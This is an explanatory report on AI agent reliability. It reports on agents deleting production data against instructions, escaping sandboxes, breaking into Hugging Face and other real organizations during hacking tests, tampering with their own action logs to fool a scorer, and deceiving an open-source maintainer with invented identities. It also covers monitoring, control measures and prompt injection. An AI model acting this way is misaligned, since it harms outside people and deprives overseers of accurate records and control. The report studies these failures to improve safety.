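A bug in a program that renumbers pages might garble the numbers, but it is very unlikely to delete an unrelated file. Ordinary programs sometimes destroy files they were never meant to touch, but only through the few operations their programmers wrote into them. An agent with access to a command line can compose new operations as it works and do anything its permissions allow. The damage it can do therefore depends on those permissions, even when its task is small.

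Agents also behave differently from one run to the next. Suppose that a certain situation arises *f* times per hour of use, and that the agent responds with a harmful action in a fraction *q* of cases. The situation then causes

*E* = *fq*

failures per hour. For a typical bug, *q* is 1, since the same input in the same state produces the same failure. For an agent it might be 1%. A tester who puts the agent in that situation *n* times will see no failure at all with probability

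(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 1%, the agent has a 37% chance of behaving well in all 100 trials. The tester would need about 300 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Real agents also misbehave in some runs and not others. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times, and agents took unauthorized action on the internet in 10 of the runs. Differences between the models explain part of that variation.

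This difference from bugs is one of degree. The AWS outage of October 2025 depended on the exact timing of two programs, and engineers could have repeated the same steps many times without causing it. The mathematics of reliability growth also applies to such faults, because it depends only on the rate *E*, not its cause. But a failure that appears once in 100 trials is harder to reproduce and diagnose, and it is harder to tell whether it has been fixed.

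An agent can correctly explain a rule it has just broken, whereas a conventional program has access only to its code, not to the programmer's intentions. When Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion, it quoted a rule against destructive commands and listed the ways it had violated its principles, which Crane calls a confession.

The agent's explanation is weaker evidence than it looks. A language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it describes what led to the action. The text shows that the model could connect the rule with the deletion after Crane had pointed out the problem, but not that the rule affected its processing beforehand. The rule it quoted also forbids destructive *git* commands, and deleting a Railway volume is not a command in git, a program for managing versions of code. The agent therefore did not break the rule's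 literal wording, although a sensible engineer would have seen that its purpose covered the volume too.

The Replit case is a clearer example of an agent acting against an instruction, since Lemkin had explicitly told the agent to change nothing. In other cases the agent may have misread the situation rather than the instruction. Cross relays an unverified story about a developer who told Claude Code to modify only a copy of some files. Reportedly, a Windows feature that links one folder to another made the originals look like part of the copy, and the agent deleted about 48,000 of them. A conventional cleanup script could have made the same mistake.

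*Reckless* is a useful word for the cases in between, where an agent takes a risky action despite available signs that the action may do damage. If Crane's account is right, the PocketOS agent was reckless, because it could have looked up which environment the volume belonged to or read Railway's warning that deleting a volume deletes its backups. An ordinary program cannot be reckless in this sense because it has no general ability to look for such signs and take them into account.

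### Bugs and operators' mistakes

Some agent accidents are ordinary software bugs. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Claude erased a developer's files in August 2026 because of a variable collision, in which two parts of a program use the same name for different things. Human programmers have long made the same mistake.

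The four main cases look more like mistakes by a person operating a computer. At PocketOS, no component malfunctioned in the usual sense. Abdelwahab writes that the API treated the agent's request as it would any other with a valid token. A new employee with the same token and the same wrong idea about the volume could have done the same harm. One of Grigorev's readers made the same comparison, asking whether he had also written a blog post after accidentally erasing a server by hand. The Uptime Institute's survey of data centers showed that such mistakes by people are an old and serious problem.

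Each of the weaknesses that let the agents' mistakes do so much damage can still fairly be called "an ordinary bug". An API that deletes a disk without delay has a design fault, and so does a backup that disappears along with the original. These faults showed up in use, the victims complained, and the people responsible could repair them. Within days of the PocketOS accident, Railway had changed its API so that every deletion waits 48 hours. This change is a familiar kind of reliability growth, and it protects all of Railway's customers from careless people as well as from agents.

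The description fits the agent's own choice much less well. No one can point to the line of code that made the agent guess, and if Crane had run the task again, the same agent might have stopped to ask. The comparison with an operator fits better, but an employee who had wiped a company's database would remember it, while an agent usually starts its next task with no memory of the accident unless someone supplies one. Any lasting improvement therefore has to come from the agent's developer or from the system around it.

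Grigorev chose to change the system. He moved the state file to shared storage, set up backups that Terraform does not control, and now tests every night that he can restore the database. He also stopped letting the agent run commands, and now reviews each plan and carries it out himself. This last safeguard deals with the agent's bad choices directly, but it makes the agent much less useful. Claude Code lets users require their approval before certain actions, but Nolan reports that some programmers prefer to let it act alone to save time. For them, the safeguard's *C* is the time they would spend every day approving commands that are nearly always harmless, and most of them have never lost a database.

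## Whether a corrected agent failure stays corrected

Most of what Grigorev changed after losing his database will still protect him when he switches to a newer model. His nightly restore test and separate backups work the same way whichever agent he uses. Anthropic could instead have trained its model to be more careful with Terraform. That would have helped every user of the model, but nobody could be sure that the next model would be as careful.

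After an accident, people can change the agent's surroundings or the model itself. Neither offers as much assurance as correcting a line of code, after which the same input usually gives the right result until someone edits the program again. Narrower permissions limit the damage but leave the agent as likely as before to make the bad choice. Further training makes the bad choice less likely, but it also adjusts numbers that the model uses for everything else.

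### Changing the surroundings

A mistake that would usually only produce a wrong answer in a chat can delete a file or leak a secret when an agent makes it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, therefore treats reliability as a problem of the whole system as much as of the model.

The most durable fixes work no matter what the model does. Claude Code, for example, has an optional sandbox for the commands that the agent runs. According to Claude Code Docs' *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the user decides which files and network addresses those commands can reach, and the operating system enforces the limits. The same limits apply when a new model replaces the old one. But they cover only shell commands and the programs those commands start. The agent's own file tools run outside the sandbox, so the sandbox alone will not prevent every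 mistaken change to a file.

Confirmation steps lose their effect sooner. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests, and paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. Someone who has approved a hundred harmless commands is less likely to notice that the next one deletes a database.

Owners also loosen permissions as agents become more useful. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. A year later, that level of access was routine. The company says better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the damage one failure could do keeps growing. If failures became ten times rarer but each did ten times as much damage, the expected loss would stay the same.

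Testers have changed their agents' surroundings too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, which was standard in such tests at the time but no longer is. Without that access, the failure should be much harder for later models to repeat, whatever their training.

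Anthropic made a broader set of changes after similar incidents in tests run by an outside partner. Collab365's *Anthropic makes agent evaluations stop on sandbox escape* lists sandboxes without internet access, explicit instructions about what the agent may touch, a check for escape routes before each run, and live monitoring that can block an action and end the run. Having several safeguards is useful because any one of them may fail. A misconfiguration had connected the earlier tests, which everyone thought were isolated, to the internet.

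The main weakness of changing an agent's surroundings is that the change protects only the places that adopt it. Railway's 48-hour delay, for example, does not protect customers of other hosting companies.

### Changing the model

Training changes a model for all its users at once, but a developer cannot easily limit the change to one failure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that in long test conversations, the model handled questions about biological weapons better than its predecessor, Opus 5, but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. A newer model can therefore do worse than its predecessor on some problems. The two releases differ in many ways, though, so the comparison doesn't prove that training against one problem made another worse.

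Checking that a repair has worked also takes many runs, because an agent may pass a test by luck. To be 95% confident that a failure now happens in fewer than one run in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. A developer with 500 past failures to recheck would need 1.5 million runs for each new model, compared with 500 for a conventional program.

Some failures respond well to training. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents work on ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, tried them on a model, and kept improving them. Anthropic reports that for all ten failures, the agents found a method that raised the safety scores without making the model less capable. On deception, the agents closed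 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for human researchers. For a model that was honest in 60% of test cases, closing 85% of the gap would mean being honest in 94%.

The methods also helped on tests that the agents had not worked with, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This matters for whether repairs last, because a new model doesn't automatically keep its predecessor's training, but a developer can apply the same method again. However, this kind of research requires a failure that someone can already measure. Public benchmarks exist for deception, but probably nobody had a test for guessing which environment a storage volume belongs to until an agent guessed wrong.

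A cheaper way to correct an agent is to give it notes on its earlier failures. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al. (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tried this on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. They ran each task three times, had a language model turn the successes and failures into a plan, and gave the agent that plan for the next three runs. They then revised the plan and repeated the process. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed in all three runs.

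| Agent's model | No plan | First plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 61.8% | 65.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 38.2% | 43.5% | 42.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% |

The first plan made Claude significantly worse. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that the model reviewing the runs gave incomplete advice because Claude often solved tasks by writing code, whose effects the reviewing model could not see. The researchers also told the reviewing model which runs had succeeded, which gave the plans an advantage that a real user's notes would lack.

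Small changes to its environment can also make an agent fail at a task it completed before. When the researchers made purely cosmetic changes to the screen, the share of tasks that Claude completed in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. An agent that handles a situation correctly in testing may therefore fail when a customer's screen looks slightly different.

### When a new model replaces the old one

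The *K*/*t* law describes software in which fixed faults stay fixed. AI developers replace their models every few months. A new model resembles newly written code, and Anderson says that experienced testers find most faults in new code.

Let *T* be the total hours of use that a model gets before its replacement. If the developer corrects each failure while the model is in service, the failure rate at the end is about *K*/*T*. If none of those corrections carries over, the next model has to start again, and by the end of its own life it reaches the same rate. However many models follow, the failure rate never falls below

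*K*/*T*,

unless *K* falls or *T* grows. Progress then has to come mainly from a lower *K*, which means models that have fewer or rarer faults on the day of release.

For example, suppose *K* is 100 and each model gets ten million hours of use. The table gives each model's failures per million hours at the end of its life.

| Model | Every repair carries over | No repair carries over | No repair carries over, but *K* halves with each model |
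|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2nd | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 3rd | 3.3 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 5th | 2 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 10th | 1 | 10 | 0.02 |

Losing every repair is serious only if new models are no better than old ones at release. If *K* halves with each new model, then by the third model the agents fail less often than software that keeps all its repairs. Keeping repairs divides the failure rate by the number of models so far, which is three at that point, while halving *K* twice divides it by four.

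Heavier use raises *T*, but it helps less than one might expect. If people use a model for *u* hours a day over *D* days, then *T* = *uD*. On the last day the model causes

*u* × *K*/(*uD*) = *K*/*D*

failures. With *K* at 100 and a new model every 120 days, that is a little under one failure a day, whether the model has a thousand users or a million. More users expose faults sooner, which lowers the rate per hour, but they also run into the remaining faults more often.

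The *K*/*T* floor is optimistic in one respect, because developers often leave a released model unchanged and save their corrections for the next one. While such a model is in use, its performance improves only if its surroundings improve.

In practice, something always carries over. Railway's delay, Claude Code's sandbox and Grigorev's backups will all be there when the next model arrives. So will the tests that past failures inspired and the data that developers used in training, although these help only if the developer uses them again. Suppose that each model starts with the benefit of a share *c* of the use behind its predecessor. After many generations, the floor settles at

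*K*(1 − *c*)/*T*.

If half of the benefit carries over, the floor is half as high, and if 90% does, it is ten times lower.

Nobody can yet put real numbers into these formulas. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why measures such as the MTBF do not transfer directly to agents. It is unclear what counts as a failure, since an agent can get the right result in an unsafe way. Agents also have no fixed pattern of use, and the software and data around them keep changing. Researchers can still give successive models the same tests to check roughly whether *K* is falling.

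### Reliability from one generation to the next

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted each task five times, and the tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest.

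They measured several aspects of reliability, including whether an agent gets the same outcome every time. If it succeeds at a task in a share *p* of its runs, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)².

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36.

Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on GAIA. Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found a similar weakness in a GPT-5 agent, which completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% all ten times.

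These results are less discouraging for the prospect of safer agents than they sound. Rabanser and colleagues designed their consistency score to be independent of how often an agent succeeds. An old agent that always fails at a task is perfectly consistent, while a new one that succeeds four times out of five is not. But the new agent fails much less often, so it is more reliable in the usual engineering sense.

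The overall score also excludes rule violations, because averaging them in could hide rare disasters. These violations are closer to the accidents this report covers, and they became much rarer. In the customer service tasks, which had rules such as checking a customer's identity, the most capable recent models broke the fewest rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and severe violations were rare. These results are encouraging, but they come from 26 tasks, and a language model identified the violations.

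Anthropic's tests show larger improvements between neighboring models. One test measured how often agents operating a graphical interface took unintended shortcuts (roughly what the test calls "hacking") despite instructions not to. *Section 4a*, a summary of the company's results, gives a rate of 31.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS accident, and 3.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

### The sandbox tests

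The most relevant measurements come from Siren, a test that tempts an agent to break out of its sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic built the test and now runs it on new Claude models before release, so the test carries over from one model to the next.

Each scenario gives the agent a routine task in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness. Something outside the sandbox, such as a password or a file, would help the agent finish. This resembles the PocketOS accident, where the agent solved its problem with a token it should not have used. Yang (杨, 2026) writes in a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, that there were 26 kinds of weak sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. Some task descriptions stressed urgency, but none told or allowed the agent to leave the sandbox. The models ran without the safeguards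 that Anthropic adds to its products, and a stronger outer sandbox protected real systems.

According to Yang, Mythos 5 used outside resources without reasonable authorization in 25.8% of the scenarios. The figure was 12.7% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2. But these newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

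Anthropic reported fewer sandbox escapes when it released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). In Siren, misuse fell by more than 90% from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2.

The improvement appeared in models fresh from training, without product safeguards, as we would expect if *K* were lower. Anthropic has not established the cause, though its researchers think training models to respect boundaries may have contributed.

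The blogger claudenews (2026) reports in *When an agent can escape* that Anthropic cautions the newer models may have become more careful because they suspect a test. To explain the whole fall from 25.8% to 1.6%, suspicion would need to have stopped the newer models in about 94% of the cases where they would otherwise have misused something outside, which is a large share but not impossible. A model can suspect a test without acting differently, so some of the improvement is probably real, but how much would carry over to ordinary work is unknown.

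Reducing one kind of failure did not reduce every kind. Mythos 5.1 misused outside resources half as often as Mythos 5, but Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, as it was more likely to lie when instructed to.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tried changing the agent's surroundings. In one version, they told the agent what kind of sandbox it was in, what it could not access, and that it should stop and report if it lacked permission. These instructions alone made the models reach outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. The researchers then added a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox and an automatic check on each action before it ran. With all three measures, misuse fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

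For Mythos 5, these measures worked better than replacing the model. They cut misuse from 25.8% to 0.1%, while the newest models had rates of 0.6% to 1.6% without them. The comparison slightly favors the measures, because O'Rahilly and Kaviani tuned the automatic check on the same test. Instructions also work only if the model follows them, and the agent at Replit did not. Anthropic warns that the measures are no substitute for repairing the sandbox.

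### More accidents, but perhaps fewer per task

Outside the laboratory, people mostly learn about agents' reliability from growing lists of incidents. The number of accidents on a list is

use × accidents per unit of use × share of accidents that people report.

If use of agents grows tenfold and the list of reported accidents only threefold, the accident rate has fallen by 70%, assuming people report the same share as before. If they have also become twice as likely to report an accident, the rate has fallen by 85%. Society still suffers more accidents in both cases, so the count matters for deciding how much to spend on protection, but only the rate can show whether repairs last.

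Even the rate of accidents per task can mislead if people are giving agents harder and riskier work. An agent might become much safer at every task it did last year and still have the same accident rate, because its owner now lets it manage the company's servers.

The incident rate also depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems, or one per 47,000 transcripts. After finding a fourth in a set of transcripts it had missed, the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Four incidents in that larger set is about one per 120 million transcripts.

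The second rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first because most of the extra transcripts came from work in which such a break-in was unlikely or impossible, not because the models behaved better. In AISI's exercise, where the agent had a hacking task and a working internet connection, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. All these rates can be correct, but they measure different things. Someone who gives an agent access to a live database needs to know how often agents with that kind of access do damage, and the average over everything agents do will greatly understate that risk.

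Companies that run agents could publish more useful figures, because they can see both the failures and how much the agents are used. Anthropic says that when it monitored Mythos 5.1, it found certain kinds of misbehavior in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked. One figure can't show a trend, and 0.01% of 100 million responses would be 10,000 cases. But if a company reported the same rate for each new model, counting only tasks in which the agent could have done serious damage, outsiders could see whether corrected failures were coming back.

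## When an agent's failure resembles an attack

An agent that meets an obstacle may try one route after another until something works, so a hard task can give it dozens of chances to do damage. A failure rate per task counts all of these as one chance.

### Fifty attempts

Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of taking a route that does damage. An agent that makes only one attempt does damage 1% of the time. If it makes *n* independent attempts, the probability of damage is

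1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 39% for 50 attempts. The agent has become no more careless from one attempt to the next. It has simply had more chances.

How many attempts an agent makes depends on how hard the task is and how readily the agent gives up. Let *d* be the chance that an attempt does damage, *s* the chance that it completes the task harmlessly, and *g* the chance that the agent then gives up. If none of these happens, the agent tries again. With no time limit, the probability that the task ends in damage is

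*d*/(*s* + *d* + *g*).

The table gives this probability when *d* is 1%.

| Task | Harmless success per attempt | Chance of giving up per attempt | Probability of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 0 | 2% |
| Hard | 5% | 0 | 17% |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Impossible, but the agent sometimes gives up | 0 | 10% | 9% |

An agent that keeps attempting an impossible task forever will eventually do damage, however small *d* is. Even a modest tendency to stop removes most of that risk.

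Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate the risk. If half of all agents would never take a damaging route and the other half had a 2% chance of taking one on each attempt, the average chance per attempt would still be 1%, but the risk over 50 attempts would be 32% instead of 39%.

An attacker would do much better than 1% per attempt, because attackers look for routes that do harm and aim each attempt at the weakest point they know of. An agent looks for routes that finish its task, only some of which do harm. The agent at PocketOS used a token it found because the token would help with the job, and it would presumably have ignored an equally powerful password to the payroll system. An agent therefore tests only the safeguards between it and its goal, but it may test them as persistently as an attacker would.

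### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards that normally stop its models from doing such work, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. The agents escaped this isolation, began working together and broke into Hugging Face.

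OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of this to agents that rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a previously solved one. Some agents also turned to riskier strategies as they put more effort into a task. The formula predicts both findings when *s* and *g* are close to zero.

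Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, conducted an independent investigation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

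In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive was to find out how the scoring worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and reject any flag they had got by cheating. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the break-in did nothing for their scores.

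In some ways the agents behaved like attackers. They exploited vulnerabilities that nobody had known about, which ordinary use might never have exposed. They also adapted to repairs. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the internal system that the agents were misusing, which wiped their message board, and within days they had set up another by a different method. The case for treating agent accidents as a reliability problem depends on the assumption that nothing adapts to a repair. These agents still had unfinished tasks, so when one route closed, they looked for another.

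In other ways, the agents were unlike a criminal gang. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part because they judged it unethical. A few acted to stop the transfer of private data. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in.

Many agents also tried to falsify evidence. At least 20% of those in the investigators' sample showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained false entries, all of them small tests. Where the agents gave a reason, it was always to fool the scoring program, not a person. That is less sinister than a plan to deceive OpenAI, but people rely on the same records to find out what an agent did.

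### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search in which Anthropic found four break-ins of its own. In each exercise, Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a flag. The instructions wrongly said that Claude had no internet access, and did not say which systems were off limits.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that its target was real |
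|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Argued that it was in a simulation |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, took user data and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 other targets when it could not reach its own, and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
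| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort the task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, which left time for many attempts. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions, most of them aimed at getting its package published.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic at first judged the first three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, since the models had been told that everything was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased toward carrying on.

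The change rests largely on experiments with the Mythos 5 run. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, and the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers then restarted the run just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The model became much more likely to write that the target might be real, but was about as likely as before to publish the package. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, and it still looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of the reruns.

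A person who kept explaining away such evidence would look dishonest. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, though some of its later answers contradicted each other. The models in the four incidents did not try to hide evidence of their actions or pursue goals beyond their tasks.

Another experiment shows that the chance of damage can rise during a run. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped 90% of the time. With one step in between, it stopped 55% of the time, and with three, 40%. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model continues a course of action partly because it has already begun it.

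If momentum raised the risk from 1% per attempt to 3% halfway through 50 attempts, the total risk would be 64%, compared with 39% if the risk per attempt stayed at 1%. An instruction given at the start of a long task would also become less effective as the work went on.

The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it looks, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran that part of the exercise. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so the figures are a poor guide to what they would do on the real internet.

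These break-ins went unnoticed without anyone having to conceal them. When Anthropic contacted two of the affected organizations in July, neither had detected anything. An agent may harm people who don't use it and don't know that anything has happened, so they cannot report the failure.

### Deception in the British tests

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a more troubling case from the institute's hacking exercise. One agent, running on Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered returning under a new name.

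The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone. But AISI warns that in several cases the only safeguard was an alert person.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. AISI thinks deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task, as damage does in the arithmetic above. The agent needed a human reviewer's approval, and lying was one way to get it. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, which would encourage it to look for a forbidden one. This cannot fully explain the behavior, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

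Deception distinguishes some agent failures from ordinary bugs, which do not conceal evidence of what went wrong. If an agent's search for a solution sometimes leads it to hide what it did, some of its failures will be missing from the reports that developers use to make it safer. It is unclear how far this was deception in the human sense, because AISI cannot yet determine when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, but the reports would be incomplete either way.

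### What a hacking test can show

All these agents were working on hacking tasks with some safeguards switched off. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Mitchell thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incidents possible. Security executives quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* also blame preventable weaknesses in the test environments.

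Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research company Apollo Research, draws a different lesson from the same events. Agents from several developers repeatedly chose routes nobody had authorized. Hobbhahn points out that the developers have not managed to prevent this, even though they have billions of dollars at stake.

Mitchell's point is a good reason not to apply the rates from these tests to an agent that books flights, because an agent told to break into something is far more likely to take a damaging route. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. If the same factor applied to each attempt in the earlier example, the risk over 50 attempts would fall from 39% to about 0.5%. This sensitivity to instructions and software is also one of the clearest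 differences between an agent and a human attacker.

Hobbhahn's point still holds, though, because the behavior also occurs outside hacking tests. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left a test environment or faked results. Like the other incident counts, this one does not include a rate.

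According to Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the common factor in the tests was that nobody was monitoring them properly. OpenAI already had a system that reads its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not using it on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version of that system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

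### The dispute over the security mindset

Long before these incidents, people disagreed about whether AI developers should think like security engineers. Bruce Schneier distinguishes good engineering, which involves thinking about how to make things work, from the security mindset, which involves thinking about how someone could make them fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known advocate of applying that mindset to AI. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is written as a conversation between a security professional and a philanthropist who doubts that security needs to be a separate subject.

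*AI safety mindset*, which Yudkowsky edited with others, contains the central argument. To build a bridge, an engineer has to find one design that stands up. To build a secure system, an engineer has to find a design that survives every attack its opponents can think of, including attacks the engineer has never imagined. A powerful AI creates a similar difficulty even if it has no hostility toward anyone. It searches for whatever action scores highest by its own criterion, *U*. Its designers can expect a harmless result only if

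the highest *U* of any harmful action < the highest *U* of any harmless action.

To be sure of this, they would have to consider every harmful action the AI might find.

The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical design for an agent that maximizes a reward signal. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that programmers would control the signal and use it to train the agent. Hutter's student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent could get more reward by seizing control of the signal. AIXI would then be doing what its formula specifies, so this would not be a malfunction.

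ExploitGym was a small, real instance of the same problem. When a task is impossible, the best harmless action is to report failure, but that scores nothing. Any cheating that seemed to have a chance of passing would score higher.

Quintin Pope replies by repeating the original objection that training has no opponent. Pope also doubts that intuitions from security apply to machine learning, which tolerates changes much better. Developers can double the size of a model or swap neighboring layers and it will usually still work, whereas swapping two steps in a cryptographic procedure may ruin it. On this view, an AI does not have to withstand every possible input if it tends to avoid situations that would corrupt its behavior, as decent people do. Pope grants that an AI with bad values would itself be an opponent, but thinks developers should aim not to create one.

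Evidence from 2026 complicates the claim about training. In one of the training runs that led to the model behind the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common as training went on, and that training had rewarded it. Gradient descent strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, so if a model happens to find a flaw in the grading, training will reinforce exploiting it. The resulting behavior can resemble the work of an opponent even when there is none.

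Other evidence supports Pope. Anthropic found that biased reasoning did not increase during the training runs it examined, and that it had declined from one production model to the next. Adding more training aimed at good behavior reduced it further. So training can also make reasoning less biased, and no adversary undid the improvement.

Pope's test of whether a system steers toward or away from trouble gives a mixed result. The agents that left the message board steered away from trouble. Mythos 5 usually stopped when someone had just reminded it of the limits, but without a reminder it found reasons to continue despite the warning signs.

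Pope and Yudkowsky are partly arguing about different stages. Pope's argument is strongest for training, where the developer controls the process, and weakest for a capable agent working on a task it cannot finish. The reverse is true of Yudkowsky's argument. Even *AI safety mindset* accepts that the AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right, so the strain it describes depends on how hard the system searches and how far its goal is from what people want.

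In *Security Mindset*, the security veteran elspood argues that a system will exhibit any failure that nobody designed it to withstand. This is too strong as a general claim about software, because Hoare's telephone exchanges contained huge numbers of faults that users never encountered, and elspood admits that people can be lucky and not trigger a failure. The claim is closer to the truth for an agent that keeps searching. Anthropic's models failed in a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic had never tested them under those conditions.

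Elspood used to ask developers to write three "abuser stories" for every new feature, each describing a way someone might misuse it. Before giving an agent a task, its owner could likewise write down three disastrous ways to complete it, then check whether the agent's permissions allow them. This would not catch everything, but someone who asked what a blocked agent might do with an open internet connection could have foreseen at least part of what happened in 2026.

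AISI admits that it did not reconsider the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to MIRI's dialogue, anticipates this difficulty. It says that the builders of a very new kind of system have to invent their own ways to guard against attack, because they can't look up established practices as a careful person could for a simple system.

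### Instructions from an attacker

Unlike the failures described so far, a prompt injection requires an outsider, who plants text in something an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent follows it as an instruction. The attack is possible because a language model receives its owner's request and the material it reads as one stream of text. The model has to distinguish instructions from information, and it can get this wrong.

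An attacker can make a very rare failure common. Suppose a certain wording causes an agent to send private files to a stranger one time in ten, and the wording appears in one in 100 million honest documents. The agent would accidentally leak files about once in a billion documents, and its owner could reasonably ignore the danger. But if an attacker puts the wording on a web page, one in ten of the agents that read the page will leak their files. The agent hasn't changed, but the attacker now controls how often it encounters the wording.

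An attacker with access to the same model can also try a thousand wordings in private and use the one that works best. This is Qi and colleagues' worst case, so a long safe record with harmless documents is almost no evidence of how an agent will handle hostile ones.

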